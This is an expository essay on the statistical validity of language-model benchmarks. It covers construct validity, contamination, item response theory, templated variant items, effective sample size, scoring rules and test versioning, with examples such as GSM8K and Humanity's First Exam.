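*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmark articles (53.4%) offered evidence of *construct validity*, the extent to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

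Bean and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a benchmark to explain the changes and report scores on both versions. That is sensible, but the two scores alone don't explain a gap between them. For example, in discussing GSM8K, they treat lower scores on new, similar questions as a likely sign of contamination. This inference holds only if the new questions are as hard as the originals.

### What the checks miss

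*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that checking whether a variant tests the same ability requires two kinds of correlation. Scores on the variant should correlate with scores on other tests of that ability (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If scores on altered word problems correlated more strongly with scores on a vocabulary test than with those on other mathematics tests, the problems would probably be testing reading more than mathematics.

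A reference group is the most direct check on difficulty, but published human results often lack the detail needed to define one. For example, 189 people in the US and UK took ReliabilityBench, which includes basic and advanced science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the data contain no information about individual participants. A test maker therefore cannot use the people with scientific training as a separate reference group.

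*Item response theory* estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Putting original and variant items on this scale shows whether one set is harder. However, if the models used to estimate difficulty have already seen the originals, the originals will look too easy, and the effect of contamination will be mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

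Checking the answer key with a solver would have caught the unsolvable river crossings, but most word problems need human reviewers. In *BenchBench* (2026), two people reviewed a sample of computer-generated test items, and both gave complete ratings for 146 of them. They agreed on whether an item had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement was on items that neither had flagged. At least one reviewer flagged five items, and the published figures imply that both flagged only one of these. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. Either the reviewers missed real flaws or they flagged sound items, and the sample is too small to tell which.

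Errors in the harness or the scoring can look like failures by the model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts at web and desktop tasks that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task and the automatic checker was wrong. In another seven the task was broken, for instance because a website required proof that the visitor was human. So 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The rate varied from none of 24 on one benchmark to five of 23 on two others. The study did not examine successes, so the number of false passes is unknown.

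Such errors distort a comparison most when they affect only one version. Suppose a model can solve 80% of both the originals and the variants, but the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers to the variants because of their format. The variant score falls to 72%, and the eight-point gap comes entirely from the checker. If the checker rejected a tenth of the correct answers to both versions, both scores would be 72% and there would be no gap. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured output format at least some of the time, and suggest testing the ability to follow the format separately or allowing retries.

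### What educational testing learned from generated items

Exam makers normally measure each new item's difficulty by trying it out on people. This is impractical when a generator produces thousands of items, so researchers tried predicting an item's difficulty from its designed features, or estimating one difficulty for a whole template and applying it to every item generated from it.

Expert judgement alone is an unreliable way to predict an item's difficulty. Sommer and Arendasy report correlations between experts' predictions and measured difficulty that range from 0.10 or less up to 0.80. Predictions from designed features generally correlated more strongly, mostly at 0.70 to 0.90 for generators based on a theory of how people solve the items, and at 0.89 to 0.96 for generators that also block features likely to add irrelevant difficulty.

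Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, tested a generator of this kind on 570 people, who had to continue a series of numbers. In 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each number is double the one before, so the answer is 32. The series 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8 is really two series in alternation, and the next two numbers are 5 and 10. Each template required one or more of five mental operations, such as noticing parallel series. Loe and colleagues modelled an item's difficulty as the sum of what those operations contribute:

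δ = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + q₅η₅ + ε

Each q is 1 if the item requires that operation and 0 otherwise, η is how much the operation adds to the difficulty, and ε is the part of the difficulty that the operations do not explain. The researchers tested five computer-generated items from each of 11 templates and dropped six of the 55 because their difficulty differed between subgroups of test-takers. For the remaining 49, predicted and measured difficulty correlated at 0.83, so the five operations explained 69% of the variance.

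Items from the same template mostly had similar difficulties, but one item was much harder than the others from its template, and two items from another template were much easier. These differences may have arisen because Loe and colleagues let the numbers and the type of arithmetic vary, which they did not expect to matter much.

The harm from the exceptions depends on how well the design controls difficulty. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, simulated 1,000 people taking a 30-item test drawn from 30 templates with ten items each. The table shows the typical error in estimated ability, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1.

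| Difficulty variance explained by the design | Each item has its own estimate | Items from a template share one | Difficulty predicted from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| 70% | 0.355 | 0.405 | 0.418 |
| 80% | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.392 |
| 90% | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.367 |

When templates explain 90% of the variance in item difficulty, items from the same template can share a difficulty estimate with almost no loss of accuracy. Difficulties within a template then have a standard deviation of 0.50, so someone with a 50% chance on a typical item would have a 62% chance on an item one standard deviation easier and a 38% chance on one that much harder. At 60%, the standard deviation is 1.22 and the chances are 77% and 23%, so two items from the same template can differ greatly in difficulty. Loe and colleagues' figure of 69% is close to the 60% case, though some of their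 unexplained variance may lie between templates, where it would not affect sharing.

Items from one template can therefore share an estimate if they differ only in incidentals and a trial of several of them has found a small spread. It is hard to justify skipping the trial. Sommer and Arendasy report that most projects later discarded 10% to 30% of their generated items, although generators with built-in quality control lost 1% or less. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* found that 23 generated picture puzzles fitted the Rasch model well, but still warns against using new items from the same software in practice without checking them first.

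These difficulties were all measured on people, and variants from one template that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Larger numbers, for example, made grade-school problems harder for some small language models, although the steps stayed the same. Using the method for models therefore requires repeating the trial on models, preferably ones that have not seen the originals.

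### What 5,000 answers are worth

Even if the items from a template are equally hard on average, a model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together. With m templates, k variants of each and a correlation r between answers within a template, the effective sample size is:

Effective sample size = mk ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the number of unrelated questions that would give an equally precise score. If r is 0, it equals the total number of answers. If r is 1, all the variants of a template give the same result, so it equals the number of templates. For 100 templates with 50 variants each and r = 0.5, it is 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196.

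| Templates | Variants of each | Answers | Effective sample size (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 385 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 |

With 100 templates, no number of variants can raise the effective sample size above 200 (m ÷ r), because another filling of the same template mostly retests the model on a kind of problem it has already tried. A new template tests a new kind. Templates take more work to write, since each needs its own constraints and answer rule, but in this example doubling the templates and halving the variants per template gives almost twice as much information for the same number of answers.

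The correlation has to be estimated from the data, and it makes a large difference. At r = 0.1, the same 5,000 answers would give about as much information as 847 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the score is meant to apply to other problems of the same general type. If only these 100 templates matter, extra fillings keep improving the estimate. Długosz and colleagues were interested in the wider set of problems when they resampled whole templates in their mixed-model analysis of GSM-Symbolic.

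For a model that solves 80% of the variants, treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, while using the effective sample size gives 2.9. A hard template lowers both the original and variant scores, so its effect partly cancels out in the base-variant gap. But each template has only one original. If the model answers each original once, and originals behave like any other filling, the gap also has a standard error of about 2.9 points, and an unlimited number of variants would only reduce it to 2.8. A real loss of five points could therefore easily be mistaken for chance.

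### Average, worst case or all correct

Test makers also have to decide how to combine a model's results on several variants of one task. Suppose a model tries each of four variants four times and gets 4, 4, 3 and 2 right. Three common rules for combining these results give very different scores.

| Rule | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% | The chance of a correct answer to a randomly chosen variant |
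| Worst case | 50% | The chance of a correct answer to the hardest variant in the set |
| All correct | 0 | Whether the model gets through the whole set without a mistake |

If the model tries each variant only once, the worst-case and all-correct rules are the same, because the worst result is a pass only if every result is a pass. Both rules get stricter as the number of variants grows. A worst-case score also depends on how the test maker found the variants, and a search for failures, like the one in LPDS, will lower it.

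Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used the all-correct rule on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

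The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five scored 100% under a lenient rule that gave them four tries, so they were evidently able to solve these tasks but did not do so every time. The weakest model's lenient and strict scores were 80.1 points apart.

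The drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If passing a family means answering all four questions correctly on each of four tries, a model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of the families. The models did much better, so their mistakes must have clustered on certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which fits this explanation.

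Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes sense for a test that needs to separate strong models, but it means that 85.8% presumably understates how reliably they answer easy questions in general. The score is also imprecise, because with 136 families, a score near 86% has a standard error of about three points.

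An all-correct score on variants is not comparable with an ordinary score on the originals. A model that has memorised nothing and solves 90% of everything, with independent errors, would score 90% on the originals but get all four variants right only 66% of the time. The 24-point difference would come entirely from the scoring rule. Requiring the model to solve each original four times would be fairer, but not completely fair, because repeated attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together more than attempts at four different questions. Averaging is the best rule for measuring the gap between originals and variants. The all-correct rule is more useful to someone who needs to know how often an unsupervised model will complete a set of similar jobs without an error.

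### Fresh variants or repeatable results

Using new variants for every test prevents models from memorising the answers, but two models tested a month apart get different variants. Reusing the same variants makes results repeatable, but gives developers time to train on them, deliberately or not.

A test maker could use fresh variants and still let other people check the scores by generating the variants from a seed, a number that determines the generator's random choices. The test maker would pick a new seed, test all the models at once and publish the seed with the results, so that anyone with the same software could recreate the variants. Those variants would no longer be fresh for later models, though, and a new seed wouldn't help if models had practiced on the templates themselves. Sommer and Arendasy similarly point out that if an exam template leaks, every item it can generate is compromised.

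Private test sets stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't inspect them. Google has published 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam and keeps the other 432 private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). People can check the public questions for faults, but they have to trust Google about the rest. If the two sets are equally hard, a large difference between a model's public and private scores might be a sign of contamination.

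Google is also running a public contest until December 15 to find new questions that current models get wrong. These questions should keep the exam challenging, but they will complicate comparisons over time. If they are harder than the old ones, scores will fall even for models that have not changed.

Dong and colleagues recommend giving version numbers to the tasks, the environment and the scoring program, since a change to any of them can change a score. But a different version number only shows that two scores shouldn't be compared directly. To link the versions, a test maker can include some of the same items in both, as Loe and colleagues did with two forms of their number test. If test-takers of known ability find the other items in the new version harder relative to the common ones, the test maker can adjust for the difference.

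The common items have to stay the same from one version to the next, so models are most likely to have seen them. Studies of exams have found that items become easier once test-takers share them. If that happened to the common items, a new model would look stronger on them than it is, and the link between versions would be wrong. Running some older models on the new version is a useful second check, because their training ended before the new items existed. This works only while their developers still offer them unchanged.
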